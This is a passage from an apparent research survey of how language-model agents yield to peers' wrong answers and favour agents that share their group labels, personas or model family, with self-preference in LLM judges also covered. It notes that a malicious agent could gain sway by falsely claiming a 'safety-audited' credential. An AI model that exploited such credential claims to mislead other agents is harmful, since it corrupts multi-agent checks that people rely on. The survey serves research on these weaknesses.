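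In all these experiments, the peers said little more than which answer they preferred. Real agents usually explain their answers, and the receiver often has evidence of its own. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, using pairs of agents. The first agent wrote a draft answer with its reasoning, and the second read the draft alongside the source material and gave the final answer. The tasks were database queries and questions about written passages. The main drafting agent was GPT-4o-mini, and its mistakes were real rather than planted. The five receivers included newer models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6.

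A receiver counted as able to solve a question if it answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without a draft. After seeing a draft, receivers gave wrong answers in 297 of 2,667 such cases, or 11.1 percent. The highest rate was 32 percent, for Kimi K2.6 on database queries. These figures understate the effect of a wrong draft, because many of the drafts were right. In a smaller test with only wrong drafts, GPT-4o-mini lost 27 percent of its right answers about written passages, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 16 percent and Kimi K2.6 lost 4 percent.

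GPT-4o-mini received 92 wrong drafts of database queries. It could have solved 17 of those problems alone, but it got 11 of the 17 wrong after reading the draft, even though the prompt warned that the draft might be wrong.

Gong and colleagues examined 82 cases in which a model answered correctly alone but incorrectly after reading another agent's draft. In 77 of them, the model had copied the draft's specific mistake. In one case, the question was which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, was from the United States. According to the passages, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and DeepSeek V3.2 chose Richter when it worked alone. After reading a draft that chose Wang, it wrote that the draft "oddly picks Wayne Wang" and then followed the draft "for consistency". A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, but here the model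 had clearly found the evidence it needed.

To separate the effect of a peer's conclusion from that of its reasoning, Gong and colleagues took correct drafts and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. The rest of each draft still supported the right answer. On one set of passage questions, this change overturned 12 of GPT-4o-mini's 48 right answers and 13 of DeepSeek's 51, but only 3 of Kimi's 49. On database queries, it overturned only 1 of 113 answers across the three models. At least on some tasks, then, an agent can adopt a peer's conclusion even when the peer's own argument contradicts it.

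The usual precautions did little. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the draft didn't stop it from giving up correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning helped DeepSeek reject errors that the researchers had planted, lowering the share it adopted from 45 to 9 percent on one benchmark. But it had no reliable effect on mistakes the drafting agent made naturally. A defence that works on planted errors may therefore fail when an honest peer makes a plausible mistake.

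Drafts also corrected many answers. For receivers that had the source material, drafts changed accuracy by an average of only −0.6 points, because they corrected nearly as many answers as they spoiled. Comparing only accuracy with and without drafts would hide both effects.

### The listener and the speaker

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, examined which models persuade which others. They paired open-weight models on three tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a short text is sarcastic. Each model answered and explained its choice. When the models disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation next to its own and decided again.

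The researchers repeated each round ten times to measure changes in probability. If a model calls a text sarcastic in 2 of 10 attempts when working alone and in 9 of 10 after reading a peer's argument that it is, its probability of calling the text sarcastic has risen by 0.7. A model's susceptibility is the average change in its own probability after reading peers' arguments, and its persuasiveness is the average change its arguments cause in other models.

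Among the four largest models, susceptibility varied about twice as much as persuasiveness, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10. Gemma-27B was the most susceptible on every task, with averages from 0.78 to 0.89. On sarcasm, gpt-oss-20B had an average susceptibility of only 0.28 but was very persuasive. A larger model had no consistent advantage in persuading a smaller one from the same family.

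Models that answered consistently on their own could still yield when a peer contradicted them. Working alone, Gemma-27B repeated the same label across all ten attempts at nearly every text, yet it yielded to peers more than any other model. On sarcasm, its consistency probably reflected a bias toward one label, which it gave to 92 percent of the texts although the two labels were about equally common in the dataset.

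Some models are much harder for a peer to sway when they can see their own earlier answer. On sarcasm, Llama-70B moved Qwen-72B by only 0.13 when Qwen-72B could see its earlier answer, but by 0.76 when the researchers removed that answer. Qwen-72B moved Llama-70B by 0.53 in both conditions. An experiment that hides the first answer could therefore make a model like Qwen-72B seem much easier to sway than an experiment that shows it.

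Models sometimes became more attached to their original answer after a peer contradicted it. This happened in about 15 percent of interactions on sarcasm and 7 percent on sentiment. The effect was strongest in Qwen-72B, whose low susceptibility to peers was partly due to this tendency to move away from their answers.

These scores measure how much agents changed their answers, regardless of who was right, so a low score could reflect good judgment or a failure to accept valid corrections. Accuracy improved mainly on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally fell on sentiment, the easiest.

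Laustsen and colleagues also compared listeners paired with a copy of themselves to listeners paired with a different model. Copies swayed gpt-oss-20B more than other models did, but swayed Llama-70B less. Neither result shows a preference for or against copies, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the peer's identity from the effect of how settled the listener already was. Two copies can disagree only on a text that the model labels inconsistently, while different models can also disagree on texts that each labels consistently.

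### Which cues deserve a response

A cue that influences an agent is useful only if it appears more often when the peer is right than when the peer is wrong. Hussain and Nielbo varied several cues while the peers' answer was always wrong, so their results show how much each cue adds to the pressure to switch. The table gives the share of right answers that models replaced with the peers' wrong one.

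| What the peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave the wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three gave it, a fourth gave the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four gave it plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four said they were absolutely certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four added a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The number of peers had the most consistent effect. But the receiver was told only that four other AI assistants had answered, so it could not determine whether their answers were independent.

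*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes an experiment in which zero to five of a receiving agent's five peers argue against the right answer. In these conditions every agent runs on the same model, so the peers are not independent reviewers. Other conditions vary the length and style of the arguments, and whether the opposing peers run on more or less capable models than the receiver. Capability is normally a good sign of reliability, but here the more capable peers argue against the right answer, so their skill may only make a wrong one more convincing.

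A lone dissenter among the peers helped an agent keep its right answer only when the dissenter also gave that answer. Groups with one correct dissenter overturned right answers less often than four unanimous wrong peers did, by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 points on SimpleQA. Resistance hardly changed in the Devil's Advocate condition, where the dissenter gave a second wrong answer.

Peers were less persuasive when they said they were certain. This held on all three sets of questions, for at least 21 of the 23 models on each. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat claims of certainty as grounds for suspicion. But Qu and colleagues cite earlier studies, including BenchForm, in which models followed confident peers more readily, so the effect may depend on the models or the wording. Certainty would be a useful cue only if peers were right more often when they claimed it, and the researchers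 gave the receiving model no evidence of whether they were.

On MMLU, models gave way slightly more often when the peer added a one-line reason to its answer, but this held for only 14 of the 23 models. The reason was always that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which is no evidence that the answer is correct. Hussain and Nielbo say that models read a stated reason as evidence. If so, some models were responding to the presence of a reason rather than its content.

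Better explanations carry more weight. Laustsen and colleagues swapped two models' answers and explanations, so that each model saw its own argument as the peer's and the peer's as its own. Llama-70B then changed its position less than before and gpt-oss-20B changed its position more, so both tended to favor gpt-oss-20B's argument regardless of which model it was attributed to. The quality of an argument can be a good guide to reliability, but there is no test for sarcasm that would show whether the more persuasive argument was also the sounder one.

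Labelling a peer as high-ranking had a modest effect. Qu and colleagues described one of six peers as a "team leader", "research director" or similar. In the divided group, this raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 15.6 to 20.6 percent and lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected from 32.7 to 30.4 percent. In another test, increasing the number of labelled peers from one to five made models switch to those peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. But each new label also meant one more peer supporting that answer and one fewer opposing it, so much of the increase could come from the number of supporters rather than their rank.

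Gong and colleagues detected no effect from labels that described only a draft's source. They gave receivers the same wrong drafts under different labels, on passage questions that the receivers could answer alone. The table gives the number of right answers lost.

| Description of the wrong draft | GPT-4o-mini (of 64) | DeepSeek V3.2 (of 64) | Kimi K2.6 (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft shown | 1 | 1 | 0 |
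| From a teammate | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| From an unverified tool | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| No source given | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| From a teammate, with an instruction to put the evidence first | 16 | 7 | 4 |

With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, most comparisons were precise enough to suggest that any difference was under 5 points, but Kimi lost too few answers for some of its comparisons to be informative. On a second benchmark, each model had only 8 to 15 usable questions. The result also covers only this kind of label, and a receiver might still respond to one that names a peer's group or model family.

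Ignoring the word "teammate" is reasonable, since a teammate may be good or bad at the task. But "unverified" should have made receivers more careful, and it had no detectable effect either. A title such as "research director" would deserve weight if someone had awarded it for past accuracy. Qu and colleagues attached such titles to both right and wrong answers, and receivers had no record of the peers' earlier answers, so they couldn't tell which titles to believe.

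## Favouritism based on what agents are told about each other

Receiving agents hardly reacted when researchers attributed a wrong draft to a "teammate" or an "unverified tool". Labels have a larger effect when they mark a peer as a member of the receiving agent's own group or a different one.

Psychologists first found this favouritism in people. In 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues showed that people favour their own group even when the groups are based on something arbitrary, such as a preference for one abstract painter over another. Researchers call these minimal groups. In 1990, Dominic Abrams and colleagues added groups to Asch's conformity experiment. Participants went along with an obviously wrong answer 58 percent of the time when it came from their own group, and 8 percent of the time when it came from another group.

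### Wrong majorities with a group label

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it got the question again in a fresh prompt, along with the answers of seven peers, who all chose the same wrong option and gave only its letter. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's task, in which the model compares the lengths of lines.

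One sentence in the model's instructions stated its group, and a label next to each answer gave the peer's group. The researchers tried three kinds of group. In the first, the model was in Group Blue and its peers were in Group Blue or Group Green, with no explanation of the colours. In the second, the instructions identified the model as an AI assistant, and the labels identified its peers as AI assistants or human participants. In the third, the instructions stated the model's real family, and the labels identified its peers as members of either that family or GPT.

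Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. The table shows how often they did with labels.

| Kind of group | Majority from own group | Majority from other group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 9.1 |

All three differences are statistically clear. The colours were unrelated to who was likely to be right, so a receiver that judged peers only by their reliability would have followed both colours equally often. The whole 12-point difference is therefore favouritism. Swapping the two colours changed almost nothing, so the models weren't simply favouring blue.

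Most of the colour effect came from distrust of the other group. Compared with unlabelled peers, the other group's label lowered conformity by 9 points, while the model's own label raised it by only 3. But the unlabelled condition isn't a perfect midpoint, because its prompt doesn't mention groups and, as Soffer and colleagues point out, a model may assume unlabelled participants in a study are human. This could explain why a human majority had about the same influence as an unlabelled one.

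The effect of model family is less certain when measured against unlabelled peers. A majority from the model's own family raised conformity by 3.1 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), although ten of the 12 models conformed more. One of the exceptions, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed 40.8 percent of the time without labels and less often under every label. Without that model, the rise would be 4.4 points and significant, but this is weak support because the model would be excluded for not fitting the result. The direct comparison between the two families is much stronger evidence, since both prompts have the same form and differ only in the peers' family.

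Treating model families differently could be justified if one were more reliable, but in this experiment reliability would often have favoured the outsiders. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters has good reason to defer to a GPT model, because many GPT models are much larger. Each majority came from a single family, so neither offered more independent opinions. The other family was GPT in every trial, so the models may trust all other families less, or they may have learned a particular attitude to GPT from their training text.

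### When an outsider has the right answer

In Asch's experiment, a single ally who gave the right answer lowered conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. Soffer and colleagues tested this by having one of the seven peers answer correctly. When the peers had no labels, the ally made no difference on average. Conformity was 14.1 percent with an ally and 13.3 percent without one. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less when they had an ally, while five of the smaller ones conformed more.

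With labels, the ally's effect depended on its group. The figures are averages over the three kinds of group.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When an outsider gave the right answer, the models were more likely to adopt their own group's wrong answer. Distrust alone doesn't explain this. If a receiver gave outsiders no weight, a correct outsider would leave its answer roughly unchanged. The receiver might conform a little less, since six of its own group would now support the wrong answer instead of seven. For an outsider's support to count against an answer, the receiver would have to believe that outsiders are wrong more often than random guessing would be.

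A simpler explanation is that the ally makes the groups more noticeable. In a unanimous majority every peer has the same label, so a model can easily overlook the label. One peer with a different label draws attention to the division, and the model favours its own group more. Soffer and colleagues suggest something similar for the opposite case, in which an ally from the model's own group weakened a majority of outsiders.

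The same happened when the outsider was human. With seven AI peers in agreement, the models adopted the wrong answer 17.4 percent of the time. When a human participant replaced one of the peers and gave the right answer, the rate rose to 20.0 percent. Soffer and colleagues compare this to a person who objects to a code change after several AI reviewers have approved it. The evidence for this rise is thin because its p-value is 0.045 and the researchers ran dozens of comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, so a few results at that level could be due to chance. When the models reasoned before answering, replacing a peer with the human lowered the rate instead, from 8.1 to 6.9 percent.

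### Safety credentials

A group label can also contain information about the peer. Soffer and colleagues replaced the groups with safety credentials, describing each peer as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" in one version and as "safety-audited" or "unaudited" in another. In the model's instructions, they either told it that it had the credential, told it that it didn't, or left out its own status. Leaving out the model's status separates the effect of the peer's credential from the effect of the model and peer both having it.

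| What the model knew about itself | Wrong majority has the credential | Wrong majority lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

When the model did not know its own status, peers with the credential influenced it about three times as much as peers without it. Group membership added to this effect. A majority without the credential swayed the model 11.8 percent of the time when the model also lacked it, but only 2.9 percent of the time when the model had it.

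When the credential and group membership conflicted, the credential usually had the stronger effect. Models without the credential followed a majority that had it 18.9 percent of the time, but followed a majority of their own kind only 11.8 percent of the time. The effect of membership also depended on the wording. When the majority was labelled "audited", models with the same label conformed only 1 percentage point more than models without it. When the label was "aligned", the difference was 8 points.

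An audit could be some evidence that a peer reports honestly, but it is hardly evidence that the peer can solve a logic puzzle. The models couldn't confirm that an audit had taken place, since the credential was just text in the prompt. The credential also made the ally problem worse. When the model and the wrong majority both had it and the correct ally didn't, conformity reached 35.8 percent, the highest rate in the study. A malicious agent could gain influence just by claiming a credential, and models could give less weight to an honest agent that lacks one.

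### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the group effect. It halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. When peers were labelled, the models followed a wrong majority from their own group 8.1 percent of the time and from the other group 5.6 percent of the time. Neither rate differs significantly from the 6.7 percent for unlabelled peers, so Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralises favouritism.

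The two groups still differed significantly (p = 0.001). The models were about 1.4 times as likely to follow their own group as the other group, down from 2.2 times without reasoning. For model families, the rates were 8.1 and 4.7 percent. Only the difference between AI and human peers, with rates of 8.1 and 7.4 percent, could easily be chance.

An outsider with the right answer also stopped strengthening the wrong majority, except for a rise of less than a point in the colour groups. Many models now reason by default, so developers who turn reasoning off to save money could bring back some of the favouritism without noticing.

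All of these majorities were wrong, which limits what the experiment can show about corrections. The models started with the right answer, so distrusting outsiders made them more accurate. If the same distrust applied when outsiders were right, it would make a model reject good corrections. The researchers also gave the peers no track record, so the experiment shows how models treat unfamiliar peers with different labels, but not whether they would keep favouring their own group after seeing that it was unreliable.

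### Peers with similar personas

Developers often give agents a persona, a short description of the character to play. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, used personas to vary how similar the agents were. They took descriptions of fictional Americans and generated six variants of each, from "almost same" to "completely unrelated". The receiver (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-8B) played the original character and read answers from one peer with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona.

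In one test, the two peers gave different wrong answers to questions the receiver had answered correctly alone. The receivers adopted the similar peer's answer more often, and the gap grew with the difference between the personas. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o favoured the similar peer by 4 points when one peer's persona was somewhat similar and the other's somewhat different, and by 21 points when one was almost identical and the other unrelated. Between the same two conditions, the gap grew from 1 to 20 points for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0 to 36 for Qwen3-8B.

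Lei and colleagues also tested peers that were right. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro with the most similar and the least similar personas.

| Receiver | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A right answer from the similar peer helped all three models a great deal. A right answer from the dissimilar peer helped Qwen3-8B considerably, GPT-4o only a little, and DeepSeek-V3 not at all. When the two peers' personas were about equally similar to the receiver's, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did almost equally well whichever peer was right.

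These gaps are large partly because the receiver had to choose between two peers. In another test, the receiver saw only one peer, which gave the same wrong answer under a similar or a dissimilar persona. GPT-4o adopted that answer 38.3 percent of the time from a similar peer and 30.8 percent from a dissimilar one. The rates were 34.6 and 29.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, and 75.5 and 72.6 percent for Qwen3-8B. The gaps are smaller here partly because the averages include personas that were only somewhat similar or different. Still, a coding agent that hears from a single reviewer is closer to this test than to the one with two peers.

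Personas can also contain information about competence. In Lei and colleagues' example, the receiver is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. On a mathematics question, the receiver would have a good reason to trust the data scientist more. Competence is a weaker explanation for the favouritism if the receivers' personas are varied enough, because an artist would then often have another artist as the similar peer and a technical expert as the dissimilar one.

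Favouritism between personas is also hard to interpret because the model has been told to play a role. If people tend to trust others like themselves, a model that imitates a person well should do the same. The favouritism may therefore show that the model follows its instructions, and it may not carry over to an agent without a persona.

Difficult questions seemed to increase the favouritism. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, GPT-4o favoured the similar peer more in subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70). Lei and colleagues suggest that models rely on a peer's identity when they can't work out the answer. But a model that rarely abandons its answers can show little favouritism, so greater conformity on hard questions would increase the measured favouritism even if the model's preference for similar peers stayed the same.

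In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) found much smaller effects on exam questions. They gave each agent in a pair a gender or racial persona and gave the pairs 455 questions from GPQA. One agent started with a right answer and the other with a wrong one. The researchers then repeated each pairing with the answers swapped, so the measure covers good and bad corrections equally. They also had agents try to persuade each other about 854 social and political claims. Each agent knew the other's persona.

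| Average share who adopted the other agent's position | All pairs of personas | Pairs with the same persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, exam questions, gender | 85.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o, exam questions, race | 84.6% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, exam questions, gender | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, exam questions, race | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, exam questions, gender | 54.7% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, exam questions, race | 56.9% | 62.6% |

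On the exam questions, a shared persona made a difference of at most 6 points, and for Gemini it once had the opposite effect. In persuasion, it raised agreement by 3 to 12 points for every model and both kinds of persona. Persuasion has no answer key, so those results can't show whether favouring similar agents made the models less accurate.

Some personas were also less persuasive to everyone. An agent without a persona changed its position 66.4 percent of the time when it listened to GPT-4o playing a White person, at least 10 percentage points less often than for any other racial persona. An identity label can therefore influence a receiver that shares no group with the peer. Isolating the effect of similarity requires comparing the same peer persona across different receivers. Li and colleagues do this in effect, because their averages include every persona equally often as speaker and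 as listener.

### Groups that form over many rounds

A small preference in each interaction can build up if the agents keep working together. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) ran simulations of 20 agents over 500 turns, using six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Half of the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon. On each turn, the simulation paired an agent with another at random, and the first agent chose one of six actions: compliment the other, cooperate with it, criticise it, gossip to it, offer it an alliance, or do nothing in particular.

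A fixed rule turned these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, with every score starting at 0.5. A compliment added 0.15, cooperation added 0.20, and criticism subtracted 0.15. The agents saw their current scores before choosing their next action, so past choices could influence later ones.

When Lee hid the labels, agents trusted both groups equally. When the labels were visible, agents trusted their own group more on average, by between 0.014 (OLMo) and 0.100 (Qwen3), and the gap was still growing when the simulation ended. The gap arose because agents directed more of their friendly actions at their own group. Llama, for example, mostly complimented both groups, but it complimented its own group about 12 percentage points more often and chose the neutral action more often with the other group. None of the models criticised or gossiped more when they could see the labels, so counting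 hostile acts in the logs would not have revealed the favouritism.

The simulation doesn't test corrections, and its trust scores don't estimate who is right. It is relevant to corrections because favouritism can distort the record on which later trust is based. A receiver that accepts more corrections from its own group, and counts each accepted correction as a success, will give that group a better record. A trust model such as the beta system would then give the group a higher trust score, as if the group had earned it. The receiver can prevent this by recording only outcomes that it has checked independently.

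Repeating the labels strengthened the effect but wasn't necessary to produce it. In the main version, an agent could see up to 21 labels on each turn. When Lee showed only two, one for the agent and one for its current partner, between 34 and 80 percent of the trust gap remained, depending on the model.

Model names can divide groups in a similar way. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families into two voting games. In one, at least three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. In the other, they had to agree repeatedly on whom to remove until only a few were left. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two peers of its choice. Agents gained nothing by supporting their own family.

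The researchers recorded how often each agent's next vote matched the vote that a peer had just sent it. They used an algorithm to find clusters of agents that agreed with one another, and scored how well those clusters matched the model families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Without family labels, the scores were 0.02 to 0.08. With true labels, they rose to 0.24 to 0.53 in the leader game and 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. The clusters still followed the labels when the labels were false, so similar behaviour among the underlying models can't explain the clusters.

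Because of this division, groups with visible labels needed on average 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) to reach a decision. Their success rate also fell from 96 to 81 percent.

But these games have no right answer, so agents need some other way to choose a candidate. A label that everyone can see makes it easy to coordinate, even for agents that think no better of their own family. This explanation is especially plausible for the removal game, which ended when the number of survivors fell to the smallest family's starting size or below, so keeping one family and removing everyone else was a workable plan. Del Giudice and colleagues report the same kind of split on GPQA questions, which do have right answers, so coordination is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

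### Where the preference weakens or reverses

Favouritism was much less consistent when models reviewed code labelled with a real model's name. In one small experiment, published informally by a single researcher, three open-weight models read short Python functions and decided whether to merge each one or test it first. A test would take 3 minutes and a merged bug would waste 2 hours, so testing was worthwhile if the chance of a bug exceeded 2.5 percent. The researcher kept the code the same and changed the name of the model that had supposedly written it. The main results cover 63 functions, each in a correct and a faulty version.

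None of the three reviewers favoured models from its own country. Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model, was 2.7 percentage points more likely to merge code attributed to American models when the instructions were in English. The American models Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b showed no clear preference for American names. All three reviewers are open-weight models, but they didn't consistently favour other open models. Qwen leaned slightly towards open models, while gpt-oss leaned towards closed ones.

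Evidence that models favour code from their own maker was mixed. Qwen was 5.6 points less likely to merge code attributed to its own family than code attributed to other models it recognised, and it was most willing to merge code attributed to Anthropic's models. gpt-oss became more cautious whenever the code had a named author, but the increase was smallest when that author was a model from OpenAI, its own maker, which is compatible with favouritism.

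Qwen's caution about its own family also varied with the language of the instructions, shrinking to 1 point in Chinese and disappearing in Polish. An invented model name made Qwen more likely to merge in English and less likely in Polish. An effect that changes direction between languages is unlikely to reflect a settled belief about who writes good code. The reviewers also had their reasoning turned off, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do with it on.

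Language models don't always prefer AI peers to people, either. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), human experts influenced language models more than other language models did. This appears to contradict the finding that models follow a wrong majority of AI assistants more often than a wrong majority of humans. But the label "expert", unlike "human participant", implies that the person is likely to be right, as well as being a member of another group. In the experiment on safety credentials, models without a credential gave way more often to a majority that had one than to unlabelled peers. If a claim of expertise works in the same way, both findings can be true.

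Differences in design could explain why code reviewers showed so little favouritism towards models from their own family. Soffer and colleagues told each model which family it belonged to and described some of the others as being "like you", whereas the code-review experiment varied only the author's name. A model that isn't thinking of itself as a Qwen model has no particular reason to treat another Qwen model as part of its group. Similarly, in the credential experiment, conformity to a majority with the credential rose from 19.6 to 23.5 percent when the model was told that it had the credential too.

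The number of groups may also matter. With two groups, every peer is either an insider or an outsider. The code reviewers saw names from 12 model families, including some they didn't recognise, and the familiar names carried reputations learned in training. What Qwen had learned about Anthropic's models could easily have outweighed any preference for its own family. Colours have no such reputations, which may be why they produced the clearest favouritism.

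Besides the label, the reviewers could read the code and knew the consequences of each mistake, whereas the models in the quiz saw seven bare letters. The reviewers were also choosing between merging and testing, while the quiz models had to decide whether to keep an earlier answer when a unanimous group disagreed. A coding agent that receives a correction is in a situation between these two. It usually has code to examine, but it also has an earlier answer of its own, which several reviewers may reject at once.

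### Hiding identity or telling agents to ignore it

Lei and colleagues tried three prompts meant to reduce favouritism in GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. The simplest, an identity-blind instruction, told the agent to keep playing its persona but to judge each answer only by whether it was factually correct, regardless of any similarity to a peer. The second had the agent list reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, before deciding. The third had the agent imagine the views of a neutral logician and a sceptic. All three reduced the preference for the similar peer, and the identity-blind instruction reduced it most.

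Instructions to stand firm make an agent rely less on all its peers, whereas an instruction to ignore who its peers are should only remove the difference in how it treats similar and dissimilar ones. The agent could still be too trusting or too stubborn towards both. An instruction to ignore identity also works only if the model can disregard something it has just read, and a result from one model doesn't show that others can.

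Removing the labels avoids that problem. When Lei and colleagues hid the peers' personas, the preference nearly disappeared. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing agents only a peer's task-relevant abilities, while the coordinating software keeps the model names for assigning work and tracing faults. Soffer and colleagues suggest that agents commit to an answer before seeing any peer, so that the system has at least one judgment from each agent that no label could have influenced. This protects the first answer, but the agent still has to decide what to do with later corrections.

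Hiding identity completely would also remove useful information. The receiver needs a stable name for each reviewer to keep a track record, and it needs to know when several reviewers are likely to share the same mistakes. The coordinating software could supply both without revealing the model family. For a coding agent, it might call a reviewer "reviewer 7", report that 18 of its last 20 corrections about loops were right, and warn that reviewers 7, 8 and 9 often make the same errors. The coding agent could then give their agreement less weight without knowing whether any of them runs on its own model, unless it recognised the model by its writing style.

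## Favouring the same model's work without being told whose it is

Removing the model's name from a review may not hide which model wrote it, because models differ in how they write and in which mistakes they make. Suppose two unlabelled reviewers object to the coding agent's loop, and one runs on the same model as the agent. The agent could favour that reviewer because it recognises its own style. It could also find the wording easy to predict and treat that as a sign of quality. Or it could work through the code itself, reach the same conclusion as that reviewer, and judge the conclusion correct because they agree.

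| Mechanism | What the model favours | Effect of rewriting the text in another style |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Text that it identifies as its own | The preference disappears |
| Familiarity | Text that it finds easy to predict | The preference weakens |
| Shared answers | Conclusions that it would reach itself | The preference remains |

Of the three mechanisms, only recognition depends on who wrote the text, so the other two would also favour an unrelated model with similar habits. Most of the evidence comes from judges, which are language models that grade or compare models' answers. A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own outputs above equally good outputs from others.

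### Recognising its own writing

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) first linked a model's preference for its own work to its ability to recognise that work. They collected news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. Each model saw two unlabelled summaries of the same article, one of them its own. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

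The models also favoured their own summaries. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard and GPT-4 preferred its own summaries 60 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 40 percent of the time. For each pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100 percent.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, and both became more than 90 percent accurate after training on 500 articles. The trained models that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' vowel counts, followed the same trend.

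The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A model that has learned to pick its own summary in answer to one question may keep picking it when the question changes slightly. The unrelated tasks don't rule this out, because none of them taught the model to choose its own work.

Models also find it harder to recognise their own writing when they see a text alone, as they usually do with a correction. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could distinguish authors to any useful degree, and it tended to deny having written any summary, including its own. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues later used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition, because models chose the answer they thought best.

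G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether models recognise their own writing without asking them who wrote it. As a model reads a text, it predicts each next word, either spreading its prediction over many words or concentrating it on a few. Five models with 27 to 72 billion parameters read one another's answers to 20 prompts. Each model's predictions were most concentrated when it read its own answers, even when the researchers told every model to write like a pirate. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, and absent in a version of Llama that hadn't yet been trained to be an assistant.

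G. and Lindsey also tested whether a model could report that someone else had written the start of its answer. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and inserted "Haggis is" as its first words. The model could often detect the insertion by comparing it with the topic it had been about to choose. This relied on a different mechanism from the one that concentrated its predictions. Detecting insertions this way wouldn't help a coding agent identify a reviewer's model, because the agent never intended to write the reviewer's message.

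### Familiar wording

A model can prefer its own text without recognising it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes judges as effectively equating a text's quality with how probable they find its words. A model's own text tends to score well by that standard. As G. and Lindsey recount, Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that judges favoured predictable text regardless of who wrote it. Self-preference may therefore not require the recognition assumed in the 2024 explanation.

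Some of the preference depends on style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites an experiment from *Beyond the Surface* (2025) in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Either recognition or familiarity could explain that reduction, but something else must explain the remaining preference, unless the rewriting left traces of the original style.

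Familiarity could also make models favour AI-written text in general. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested this in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which PNAS published in 2025. They had five models write descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films that already had human-written descriptions. Each model then chose between a human description and an AI-written one of the same item, seeing each pair in both orders. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose GPT-4's 36 percent of the time.

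Because the same five models wrote and chose, their choices can also show whether each model favoured its own writing. Żatuchin compared how often models chose their own text over the human version with how often they chose other models' text over it. Every model appears equally often as writer and chooser, so a writer that all the models like can't create a difference between the two averages.

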